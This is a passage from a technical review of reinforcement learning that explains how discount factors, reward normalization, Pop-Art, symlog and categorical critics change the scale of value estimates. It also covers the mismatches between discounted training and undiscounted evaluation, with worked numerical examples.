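The same formula is needed in a continuing task when transitions differ in length. *ReBound* (2026), a method for training agents to drive at high speed, treats the recovery after a collision as one long transition. For a transition of L steps, it subtracts (1−γ^L)/(1−γ) times the average reward, which is the discounted total from receiving the average reward at each of those steps.

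### A test with five discounts and three reward schemes

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) varied the discount and the rewards together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. Their agent controls a genetic algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of n bits by generating and testing variations of its best guess. At each iteration, the agent chooses how many variations to generate. Its reward is the number of additional correct bits minus the number of guesses tested. The episode ends when the algorithm finds the string or exceeds a time limit.

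The experiment compared three rewards for training a Q critic with the DDQN algorithm: the plain reward, the reward divided by n, and the reward with a negative constant added. The constant was set automatically from the rewards in an initial period of random actions. For n = 100, the table gives the area between the agent's learning curve and the performance of a good policy derived from theory, where a smaller area means better learning.

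| γ | Plain reward | Divided by n | Negative constant added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.32 | 3.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.995 | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.02 |
| 0.9998 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 4.22 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 4.26 |

With the plain or divided reward, learning was far better at the two highest discount factors. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the horizon, which is only 100 steps at γ = 0.99, while a good run at this size takes about 150. With the negative constant, learning was best at 0.99 and much worse at higher discount factors.

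The constant b helps because it lowers the true values by up to |b|/(1−γ), while an untrained network's estimates start much higher. The agent therefore rates actions it hasn't tried above those it has tried, so it explores more. In a separate test at γ = 0.99 and n = 100, constants of −1, −3 and −5 led to better policies than the plain reward, and constants of 1, 3 and 5 led to worse ones.

The size of the network's updates leveled off at about the same point for every discount from 0.99 to 1, even though the formula for the shift, |b|/(1−γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Nguyen and colleagues had suspected that the shift becomes large enough at higher discounts to make training break down. The finite length of the episodes probably explains much of why the updates didn't keep growing. With b = −3 and 150 steps left, the shift is about −234 at γ = 0.99 and −450 at γ = 1, so it only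 roughly doubles.

That leaves the poor learning at high discounts unexplained. It may be partly because the constant changes the task. The constant penalises the agent for each iteration as well as for each guess, which favours fewer iterations with more guesses in each, and a higher discount gives more weight to penalties late in the run. Training still sometimes found good policies. The best one at γ = 1 with the constant needed about 5% fewer guesses than the theory-based policy, so the damage was mainly to the speed and stability of learning. The experiment also provides little evidence about other kinds of agent, because PPO, tested without the constant, beat the theory-based policy only on the smallest problem, whatever the discount.

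### Which readings can be compared

The values one critic gives two states can be compared because both contain the same constant, which cancels when you subtract them. In the two-state example, the difference is 3.96 at γ = 0.99. In tasks that end, part of the difference may come from the time left in the episode. In every task, the difference also depends on how much weight that critic's discount gives to later rewards.

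Raw outputs from critics with different discounts can't be compared directly. In a continuing task, an output of 60 at γ = 0.99 suggests an average reward of about 0.6 per step, while an output of 200 at γ = 0.999 suggests only about 0.2. Multiplying by 1−γ puts both on a per-step scale. Some papers, including *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026), build this factor into the definition of value, so anyone comparing published values needs to know the convention as well as the discount.

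Multiplying by 1−γ does not correct the values of isolated rewards. A single reward of 1 five steps away has nearly the same value at discounts of 0.99 and 0.999, but the multiplication would make it look about ten times smaller at 0.999.

Reward centering allows a more exact conversion in continuing tasks. Naik and colleagues point out that adding R̄/(1−γ′) to the centered values, where R̄ is the average reward, gives an estimate of the ordinary values at a new discount γ′. For the paying state in the two-state example, the centered value at γ = 0.99 is 1.98, and adding 1,000 gives an estimate of 1,001.98 for γ′ = 0.999, compared with a true value of 1,002.00. The conversion requires a separate estimate of R̄, which an ordinary critic doesn't output.

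## How rescaling and normalization hide a critic's scale

The conversions above require a critic's output to be in reward units, but often it isn't. Scores in Atari games range from single points to over a million, and neural networks train poorly on targets of such different sizes. Engineers therefore rescale the rewards or the training targets, and the network learns values on the new scale.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain why size matters. With a squared-error loss, doubling the targets eventually doubles the updates to a network's last layer and quadruples the updates to the layers below. When they trained agents on 57 Atari games with the original rewards, the typical size of an update varied by more than six orders of magnitude between games. No single step size could suit them all.

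### Reward clipping

DQN, the 2015 program that learned many Atari games with the same settings, replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. A critic trained this way estimates roughly a discounted count of rewarding events. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, far more than a pellet, but each counts as 1. An output of 5 could mean that the agent is about to eat five pellets or five ghosts.

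No formula can recover the original rewards after clipping, because clipping turns many different rewards into the same number. If the log contains the original rewards, an analyst can train a new critic on them, but that critic would still estimate values for a policy shaped by the clipped rewards. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, in which clipping makes every throw that hits at least one pin optimal.

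Removing the clipping can change behaviour a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent that van Hasselt and colleagues trained on unclipped rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the agent trained on clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute the unclipped agent's lower score in Time Pilot partly to the discount of 0.99, which limits both agents to rewards within about a dozen seconds.

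### Dividing by the spread of returns

A milder method divides each reward by σ, a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. PPO implementations commonly keep a discounted sum of past rewards, R ← γR + r, and estimate σ from the past values of that sum. The critic then learns approximately V/σ, and multiplying its output by σ restores the original reward units.

σ must come from the same point in training as the critic's output, because σ changes as the agent improves. If nobody saved σ, an analyst can estimate it by comparing the outputs with discounted returns calculated from the original rewards. If those rewards are also missing, the analyst can't recover the scale.

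Dividing returns by their standard deviation σ also hides the discount, because returns usually spread out more as γ rises. Suppose an agent trains on two equally common kinds of level, one that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and one that gives 3. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and 300, and σ is 100. At γ = 0.999, the returns are 1,000 and 3,000, and σ is 1,000. The normalized values are 1 and 3 in both cases, because the factor of 1/(1−γ) cancels.

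Normalization hides less of the horizon's effect when rewards only fluctuate from step to step. Over a long horizon the fluctuations partly cancel, so σ grows only with the square root of the horizon. Making the horizon ten times longer still raises the normalized values about threefold. Real training usually mixes both kinds of variation, and improvements in the policy add lasting differences in reward like those between the two levels.

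Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that when rewards are sparse, σ can be close to zero, so dividing by it greatly magnifies rewards of any size.

The optimizer may already provide some of the benefit of normalization. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, seems to neutralize many of the scale differences in an agent with one value output. Adam rescales the updates but not the units of the output, so an analyst doesn't need to correct for it when reading the value estimates.

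### Pop-Art

Pop-Art, the method van Hasselt and colleagues propose, normalizes the critic's training targets instead of the rewards. It tracks their running mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network to output

g = (V − μ)/σ

To recover the value, multiply by σ and add μ.

The difficulty is that μ and σ keep moving. Suppose μ is 100 and σ is 20, so an output of 0.5 stands for a value of 110. Then some large targets arrive and move μ to 150 and σ to 50. The same output would now stand for 175, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. Pop-Art prevents this by changing the last layer's weights W and bias b at the same moment:

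W_new = (σ/σ_new) W

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

In the example, the output changes to −0.8, and the estimate is still 50 × (−0.8) + 150 = 110. A log of raw outputs, however, would show a fall from 0.5 to −0.8.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction on a network that converted binary numbers below 1,024 to integers, with the number 65,535 appearing once every 1,000 samples. With rescaling alone, each large target also disturbed the outputs for small numbers, and errors stayed high afterwards. Adding the weight correction largely solved this. Pop-Art without clipping did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games.

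Later results with Pop-Art are mixed. Pohlen and colleagues found it significantly worse than their own method. They suggest this was because their training data contained large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's running statistics had adapted. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, on a simple catching game. When rewards were 1,000 times larger than normal, the score was 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without. When they were 1,000 times smaller, both versions stayed near random play.

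An agent may also need several pairs of μ and σ. *Return-based Scaling* keeps separate statistics for each value output, so two outputs of 0.5 from the same network can stand for different values. Implementations often limit σ; for example, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) keeps it between 0.0001 and 1,000,000.

Subtracting the mean removes almost all of the large constant r̄/(1−γ). The table shows the results of both methods on the two-state example from the previous section, where the agent earns 2 per step in one state and 0 in the other. The results are for accurate critics and settled statistics, with one-step targets for Pop-Art.

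| γ | Ordinary values | Divided by σ of returns | Pop-Art outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 101.98 and 98.02 | 8.36 and 8.04 | 0.76 and −0.76 |
| 0.999 | 1,002.00 and 998.00 | 25.88 and 25.78 | 0.76 and −0.76 |

From the Pop-Art outputs alone, nobody could tell which critic had the longer horizon.

### The square-root transform

Pohlen and colleagues compress the values themselves, using the function

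h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1) + εx

It behaves roughly like a square root for large values, and the small term εx keeps its inverse from becoming too steep. The training target for an action becomes h(r + γh⁻¹(Q′)), where Q′ is the network's output for the best action in the next state. The algorithm thus returns to reward units to add the reward and apply the discount, and then compresses the result again. The inverse is

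h⁻¹(y) = sign(y)[((√(1 + 4ε(|y| + 1 + ε)) − 1)/(2ε))² − 1]

Pohlen and colleagues used ε = 0.01. MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment, used 0.001. With the smaller ε, h maps 100 to 9.15 and 10,000 to 109.0, so it shrinks a hundredfold difference in value to about twelvefold. A higher discount can raise a value tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, but the rescaled value rises only from 9.15 to 31.64.

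Differences between outputs are also misleading. An increase from 0 to 100 raises the output by 9.15, while an increase from 10,000 to 10,100 raises it by 0.60. An output error of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in reward units near zero and about 17 near 10,000.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that inverting h recovers the ordinary value exactly in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the recovered value is biased. If the next step yields 0 or 10,000 with equal probability, the expected value is 5,000. But the network learns the average of h(0) and h(10,000), which is 54.5, and inverting that gives about 2,780.

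The bias can change decisions. A certain reward of 3,000 has a transformed value of 56.8, so the agent would prefer it to a gamble worth 5,000 on average. The bias is reversed for losses, so the agent would treat an even chance of losing 10,000 as a loss of 2,780 instead of 5,000.

For stochastic environments, Pohlen and colleagues prove convergence only for discounts below a limit, which is about 0.02 when ε = 0.01. Their agent used a discount of 0.999 and still exceeded average human scores on 40 of 42 games, with help from human demonstrations. Replacing the transform with ordinary values significantly worsened performance in a test on six games. *Agent57* (2020) also used transformed values.

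### Symlog and DreamerV3

DreamerV3, the agent that Hafner and colleagues introduced, uses stronger compression:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Its inverse is symexp(y) = sign(y)(e^|y| − 1). Symlog maps 100 to 4.62 and 10,000 to 9.21, so a hundredfold difference looks only twofold.

Averaging random returns on a compressed scale biases a critic's value estimates, and the bias can grow with the spread of the returns. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) describes a PPO critic that learns symlog values with a squared-error loss and applies symexp to its output. If the return were equally likely to be 0 or 10,000, such a critic would learn an average of 4.61, which symexp turns into 99, while the true mean is 5,000.

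DreamerV3's own critic avoids this by averaging after the inversion. It assigns probabilities to fixed values, called bins, that range from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about −485 million to 485 million. The bins are spaced exponentially but are in reward units, and the value estimate is their probability-weighted average. If half the probability is near 0 and half is near 10,000, the estimate is about 5,000.

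| Critic | When it averages | Reading for an even chance of 0 or 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pohlen and colleagues, h with ε = 0.01 | Before inverting | about 3,850 |
| MuZero, h with ε = 0.001 | Before inverting | about 2,780 |
| PPO with symlog and squared error | Before inverting | about 99 |
| DreamerV3, symexp bins | After inverting | 5,000 |

The readings assume that each critic learns the average of its targets exactly. DreamerV3's bins span such a wide range that a stray probability of one in a million on the outermost positive bin would add about 485 to the reading.

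DreamerV3 also normalizes returns, but only for the actor. It measures the distance S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smooths it over time, and divides the actor's advantages by S or by 1, whichever is larger. If S is 200, a return 50 above the critic's estimate gives a scaled advantage of 0.25. If S is 0.4, the advantage doesn't change, which avoids magnifying noise when rewards are rare.

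The critic's values therefore need no correction for S, though logged advantages may. Since S usually grows with γ, we can also infer little about the discount from the scaled advantages. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on DreamerV3 and its return normalization.

### Categorical outputs and fixed supports

A categorical critic outputs a probability for each of many bins, as DreamerV3's does, and its value estimate is the weighted average of the bin positions. The range that the bins cover is the support. Three ways of turning targets into probabilities are common:

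- **Two-hot** divides the probability between the two nearest bins. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the MuZero paper, gives the example of a target of 3.7, which puts 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4.
- **HL-Gauss** spreads the probability over several neighbouring bins in the shape of a bell curve centred on the target.
- **C51** learns a distribution of possible returns. It takes the distribution predicted for the next state, multiplies every bin position by γ, adds the reward, and redistributes the probabilities over the original bins.

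The width of an HL-Gauss distribution partly reflects smoothing that the engineer chose, so it doesn't directly measure how much the return varies.

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with squared-error loss. HL-Gauss did better than squared error on about three-quarters of 60 Atari games, while two-hot did worse overall. Keeping the bins but training with squared error brought no gain, so the benefit came mainly from the classification loss.

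The categorical loss is also less sensitive to scale than squared error. In a test outside reinforcement learning, Farebrother and colleagues added a constant to a network's targets and raised it in steps from 0 to 32. The network trained with squared error fit the new targets more slowly as the constant grew, while the categorical networks reached similar errors at every value.

Fixed bins limit the values a critic can output. Farebrother and colleagues used 51 bins from −10 to 10 for C51 and two-hot on Atari, at γ = 0.99. At that discount, an average reward of 0.1 per step gives a value of about 10. At γ = 0.999, the same rewards would be worth about 100, but the output still couldn't exceed 10. Two critics with different discounts can therefore output the same value because both have reached the top bin.

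MuZero's support runs from −300 to 300 on the h scale, which is about −58,700 to 58,700 in reward units. MuZero averages over the bins before inverting h, so its categorical output doesn't remove the bias from chance. The paper prints εx inside the bracket that the sign multiplies, which can mislead anyone reimplementing it. As printed, the formula maps −10,000 to −89.0, whereas the formula of Pohlen and colleagues gives −109.0.

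HL-Gauss can distort values even before they reach the edge of the support, because part of the bell curve falls outside it. Farebrother and colleagues' reference code discards that part and rescales the rest. With 51 bins from −10 to 10 and their usual smoothing, a target of exactly 10 becomes a distribution with a mean of about 9.73. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains HL-Gauss critics for language models with rewards of 0 or 1 and γ = 1, so the true values lie between 0 and 1. With this code, a support of 0 to 1 would pull values near either end towards the middle.

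Categorical critics are common in recent agents. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two current methods, SimbaV2 and BRC, that use them with a fixed support. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) predicts the size of search trees, which varies by orders of magnitude, so it places its bins at negative powers of two. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the algorithm learn the ends of the support. The learned support matched a fixed one on most control tasks and did better on several, especially with simulated humanoids. An analyst working with a learned support would need the ends from the same checkpoint as the output.

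### A logarithm that evens out action gaps

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, compress values for a different purpose, to make low discount factors work. Their argument concerns the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state.

One study used a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end, where moving left is the best policy for every discount factor γ. A critic with a separate entry for each state learned this policy at any γ, but critics that shared features between neighbouring states failed when γ was too low.

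Multiplying all rewards by 100 also multiplies the action gaps by 100, but it made no significant difference. This suggests that the reason is not that a low discount factor makes the gaps too small. Adding 100 to every value made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again little changed, so small relative gaps don't seem to be the reason either.

Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the problem is how much the gaps between action values differ from state to state. In a simpler, deterministic chain with a single reward of 1, an agent one step from the goal gets a value of 1 for moving towards it and γ² for moving away, because moving away adds two steps. At γ = 0.9 the gap is 0.19. Forty steps further back it is 0.0028, or 68 times smaller, so an error of 0.01 that is harmless near the goal can reverse the choice there. At γ = 0.99, the two gaps differ only by a factor of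 1.5.

The remedy is to learn values on a logarithmic scale:

f(x) = c ln(x + γ^k) + d

The constants c and d set the scale and starting point of the outputs, and γ^k is roughly the smallest value that the critic can represent accurately. As long as γ^k is negligible, the gap in the example becomes 2c ln(1/γ) in both states, which is 0.21 when c = 1 and γ = 0.9. The output then falls by the same amount for each extra step before the reward, so it behaves almost like a measure of delay.

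Averaging logarithms would cause the same bias as symlog. Van Seijen and colleagues reduce it with two step sizes. The algorithm first moves the old estimate slightly towards the target in reward units, then moves the network's output towards the logarithm of the result. They prove that the method converges to the ordinary Q values in the tabular case if the first step size shrinks to zero. With a fixed step size, some bias remains.

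Logarithms aren't defined for negative values, so the critic has one output for positive rewards and another for the size of negative rewards. An analyst can recover Q by inverting each output y with x = e^((y−d)/c) − γ^k and subtracting the second result from the first.

On the chain, this made learning succeed at low discounts. Van Seijen and colleagues then added the mapping to DQN and tuned γ on six Atari games. The best value was 0.96, a horizon of 25 steps, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DQN. Discounts of 0.5 and 0.1 brought no improvement, so evening out the gaps didn't make every discount work equally well. They suspect this was partly because other settings had been tuned for 0.99.

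### Returning a logged output to reward units

1. Find out what the log contains. It may hold scores for the bins, the raw output of the last layer, or a value that the code has already converted. MuZero converts its values inside the network code, so the rest of the program receives them in reward units.
2. List every operation that the training code applied to rewards and targets, and undo them in reverse order. Suppose the code divided rewards by 20 and then applied h with ε = 0.001, and the output is 9.15. Inverting h gives 100, and multiplying by 20 gives 2,000. Multiplying first would give about 25,200.
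3. For a categorical critic, convert the scores to probabilities, multiply each by its bin position and add the results. Treat a reading near the end of the support as a sign that the true value may lie beyond it.
4. For Pop-Art, multiply by σ and add μ, using the statistics for the same checkpoint and the same value output.
5. Invert h, symlog or the logarithmic mapping, unless the bins were already in reward units, as in DreamerV3. If the critic averaged before inverting and outcomes depend on chance, expect large positive values to come out too low.
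6. If the code divided rewards by a running σ, multiply by the σ from the same point in training. If it also subtracted an average reward, add that average divided by 1−γ in a continuing task.
7. If the code clipped rewards, label the result as a value of clipped rewards. Going further requires a new critic trained on the original rewards.
8. Compare the results for many states with discounted returns calculated from the original rewards, using the training γ and the same policy. A constant ratio between them suggests a missing σ, and a constant difference suggests a missing μ. If the readings fall short mainly where outcomes vary widely, the critic probably averaged before inverting.

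## Why the training discount differs from the score an agent is judged by

A critic's output in reward units is still a discounted sum, but the score researchers report for the agent is usually undiscounted. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) notes that the vast majority of benchmarks, including Atari games and the MuJoCo simulated robots, measure trained agents without a discount. Actor-critic code often has a separate mismatch, in which the critic discounts future rewards but the actor's update omits a γ^t factor that the theory requires.

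### Plain totals and discounted critics

Episodes on the MuJoCo robots usually last up to 1,000 steps, but the most common discount for them, 0.99, has a horizon of 100 steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls. One policy keeps it upright for 500 steps and another for 1,000. The second policy scores twice as much, but accurate critics at γ = 0.99 give the two policies starting values of 99.3 and 100.0.

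The obvious remedy, raising γ to at least 1 − 1/T for episodes of T steps (0.999 here), generally did worse than a γ of 0.99 when *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) tested it with PPO on simulated robots. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) ran PPO on six robots with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best critic discount was always below 1, even though the agents were scored by undiscounted total reward.

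### Less noise in exchange for bias

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual justification for training with a discount when the score has none. It defines the task without a discount and introduces γ only as an algorithm setting that reduces variance but adds bias.

Discounting can greatly reduce variance. If each of the next 1,000 rewards has independent noise with variance 1, their undiscounted sum has a variance of 1,000. A discount of 0.99 lowers this to about 50, because it scales down the noise in later rewards along with the rewards themselves.

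The bias depends on how long the effects of an action last. Schulman and colleagues define a response function χ(l), the difference an action makes to the expected reward l steps later, compared with following the policy. The action's true advantage is the sum of all the χ(l), and its discounted advantage is the sum of γ^l χ(l). The two are close if the effects die out within about 1/(1−γ) steps. But suppose an action raises the reward by 1 after ten steps and lowers it by 2 after 300 steps. It lowers the score by 1, but its discounted advantage at γ = 0.99 is +0.81, so training makes it more likely.

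Their method, generalized advantage estimation, estimates the advantage from a series of TD errors δ:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The second setting, λ, is also between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 the advantage estimate is a single TD error, and with λ = 1 it is the observed discounted return minus V(s). Lowering either γ or λ reduces noise from later steps. A λ below 1 biases the estimate only if the critic is inaccurate, but a γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic, because γ changes the quantity the critic estimates.

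Intermediate values of γ gave the best results. For balancing a pole on a cart, γ worked best between 0.96 and 0.99, and for a walking biped between 0.99 and 0.995. The biped's time steps lasted 0.01 seconds, so its best horizons were only one to two seconds, in episodes of up to 20 seconds.

### The factor missing from the actor's update

An actor's policy π has parameters θ, usually the weights of a network. The gradient ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. Both versions of the update move θ in this direction for every action in an episode, in proportion to the action's value.

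| Version | Update, summed over an episode | Weight at step 0 | Weight at step 100 (γ = 0.99) | Weight at step 500 (γ = 0.99) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Σ γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(s_t, a_t) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Common code | Σ Q(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(s_t, a_t) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Q values in both rows contain the discount γ. The theory row has an extra γ^t because its objective is the discounted return from the start of the episode, and a better decision at step t can raise that return only by γ^t times the improvement. At γ = 1, the two updates are the same.

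*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) uses a small example to show the effect of omitting the γ^t factor. The state rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever the agent does. The reward is highest when the action equals the state, but the policy's only parameter is its average action, which is the same in every state. Without a discount, the best average action is about 0.5. Discounting gives the early states more weight, which lowers the best value to about 0.45 at γ = 0.995 and 0.01 at γ = 0.5. Algorithms with the γ^t factor found these lower values, while most of those without it stayed near 0.5 at every discount. The algorithms without the factor therefore did better on undiscounted total reward.

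Thomas also proves that in continuing tasks such algorithms follow the natural gradient (a rescaled version of the ordinary one) of the average reward under a condition that holds, for instance, when the policy doesn't affect which states the agent visits. In most tasks it does. Even so, Thomas recommends the corrected algorithms only when the discounted objective is essential, because their updates soon shrink to almost nothing and so make little use of the later part of each episode.

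### An update without an objective

That left open whether the common update follows the gradient of some other objective. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that in general it doesn't.

Their counterexample has two decisions in a row. The agent gets a reward of 1 on the second step if it makes the right choice both times. Two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, set the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the right choices. Writing p′ for the slope of each probability with respect to its own parameter, the common update moves

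- θ₁ in proportion to γp₁′p₂
- θ₂ in proportion to p₁p₂′

If these were the slopes of one smooth function, differentiating the first with respect to θ₂ and the second with respect to θ₁ would give the same result. Instead, they give γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ for every γ below 1. Restoring γ^t multiplies the second line by γ, which makes both lines slopes of the discounted return, γp₁p₂.

An update can be useful without being a gradient, so Nota and Thomas also looked at which policy it leads to. In another example, one parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every state, and γ is 0. Always choosing A gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing B gives −1, 2 and −100. With γ = 0, the critic estimates only the immediate reward, so A is better by 2 in the first state and worse by 4 in the second. The common update adds these differences and moves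 the policy towards B. Always choosing B is the worst policy by the plain total, at −99, and also by the discounted return, which here is the first reward. With the γ^t factor, only the first state would count, and the policy would move towards A. Nota and Thomas say that similar failures are possible at discounts of 0.99 and above if the delays are long enough.

The proof assumes exact action values and data from the current policy, and it covers the plain update summed over episodes. A revision from October 2026 states that the proof doesn't automatically extend to complete algorithms such as PPO, which maximizes a substitute objective on each fixed batch of data, or SAC, which trains on stored data and adds a bonus for randomness. Omitting the factor is still very common. Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library, and every one left it out.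 Only one of the eight papers acknowledged this, and two made false claims about the gradient.

### Why the mismatches help in practice

Zhang and colleagues investigated why discount settings that are wrong in theory often work better. They first took the undiscounted total reward as the objective and tested whether a critic discount below 1 helps only by reducing noise. Their standard PPO trained the critic on long observed returns, which are noisy at γ = 1. Replacing these with one-step TD targets improved the γ = 1 agent on four robots, but discounts below 1 still worked better.

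They then gave the critic extra data by trying several actions from the same state and averaging the targets, which should reduce noise further. This did roughly no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 performance fell significantly on four of the six robots. The averaged targets relied on the critic's estimates for states it hadn't trained on, so the γ = 1 critic apparently generalized worse.

A third experiment removed the discount altogether. The critic had one output for each horizon, and output i estimated the plain sum of the next i rewards:

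vⁱ(s) ← vⁱ(s) + α[r + vⁱ⁻¹(s′) − vⁱ(s)]

with v⁰ = 0. When the network learned only the horizons from 1 to H, the best H was usually below 1,024. In a second version the network always learned all 1,024 horizons, and the actor used output H. Now H = 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that long horizons make it harder for the network's shared layers to learn useful features, and that a short horizon helps only if those layers don't have to serve the long ones as well.

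Noise may still contribute, since long-horizon outputs can have noisier targets that also disturb the shared layers. But a simulation without sampling noise supports the explanation based on features. Zhang and colleagues computed the exact values of 100 states and the best fit to them from 30 random features, and the relative error of the fit grew with γ. They don't claim that this holds in every environment.

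They also tested the effect of omitting γ^t when the objective is the discounted return. Ordinary PPO still beat a corrected version, which restored the factor, in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and discount. To find out why, they built a third version in which late steps trained only a second policy output that shared layers with the real one. This version outperformed the corrected PPO in all eight cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in five, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning better features on the late data.

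The benefit depends on late steps resembling early ones. Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of every reward after the discount weight fell below 0.05, which takes 59 steps at γ = 0.95. Ordinary PPO then did much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 cases. A lower discount can also act as a regularizer when data are scarce.

### From a value at one discount to a value at another

The corrections introduced earlier for converting values from γ to a higher discount γ′ come from a series that Tang and colleagues derive. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let r be the list of expected rewards. The Bellman equation for all states at once is V_γ = r + γPV_γ, so V_γ = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. At the higher discount, splitting γ′ into γ and the remainder gives

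V_γ′ = r + γPV_γ′ + (γ′ − γ)PV_γ′

Moving the middle term to the left and multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ gives

V_γ′ = V_γ + (γ′ − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹PV_γ′

The unknown V_γ′ still appears on the right. Substituting the whole expression for it again and again leaves only V_γ:

V_γ′ = Σ (γ′ − γ)^k ((I − γP)⁻¹P)^k V_γ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The first term is the original value. The next is calculated by treating the critic's values at later states as rewards and adding them up with the old discount. If the reward is always 1 and the discount changes from 0.99 to 0.999, the terms are 100, 90, 81 and so on, and they add up to 1,000.

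Tang and colleagues also give an exact form that needs no series:

V_γ′(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + (γ′ − γ) E[V_γ(s₁) + γ′V_γ(s₂) + γ′²V_γ(s₃) + …]

A single critic output is not enough for the conversion, because two states with the same V_γ can lead to different later states. An interpreter needs both discounts, critic outputs in reward units, and either P or runs of the same policy from the state in question. The runs must be long enough for the new horizon. The interpreter can estimate the terms of the series from a run by reading the critic at randomly spaced later states. For a conversion between discounts of 0.99 and 0.999, the gaps average 100 steps, so the 21 corrections mentioned earlier need about 2,100 steps.

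Converting values to a higher discount factor also magnifies the critic's errors. If every output is too high by 1 at γ = 0.99, the converted value at 0.999 is too high by 10. With sampled data, each further term of the series reduces bias but adds noise. In a ten-state test by Tang and colleagues, the total error fell at first and then rose slightly as terms were added. In training, they mixed the first correction into PPO's estimates with a weight of 0.01, which generally improved results on the simulated robots.

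The exact form also shows what the common actor update omits. If every episode reaches a true ending, γ′ can be 1, and the plain total becomes a weighted sum of the values V_γ of the states along the way. A policy change affects this sum by changing both the values and which states the agent visits. The common update accounts only for the change in values, so Tang and colleagues call it a partial gradient of the plain total. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise treats it as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient. This omission explains why the update can work well on the usual benchmarks and still fail in Nota and Thomas's example.

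### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Tasks such as routing internet packets have no final total to approximate. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* argues that discounting doesn't supply a proper objective for these tasks either. The standard definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy exists, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent it. If one policy the network can represent has a higher value in some states and another has a higher value in the rest, the definition gives no way to choose between them.

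Averaging the values over states would settle the matter, but someone has to choose the weights. Weighting by the starting states favours the beginning of a task that never ends. The natural alternative is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it. With these weights the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so averaging both sides of the Bellman equation gives v̄ = r̄ + γv̄, or

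v̄ = r̄/(1−γ)

In the earlier two-state example, the values 101.98 and 98.02 average to 100. The policy with the highest average value is then the one with the highest average reward r̄, so the discount γ does not affect which policy ranks highest.

γ still changes the problem that greedy algorithms solve. A greedy agent might repeatedly choose between two five-step loops, one that pays 1 on the first step and one that pays 2 on the last. The second loop has twice the average reward, but the agent picks it only if γ is above 0.84.

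The paper recommends maximizing the average reward directly, and *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* does this with a variant of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. The objection about incomparable policies matters less when the network is flexible enough to approximate a policy that is best in every state. Even then, a discount that is too low for the task is still a problem.

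### Blackwell optimality and its unknown threshold

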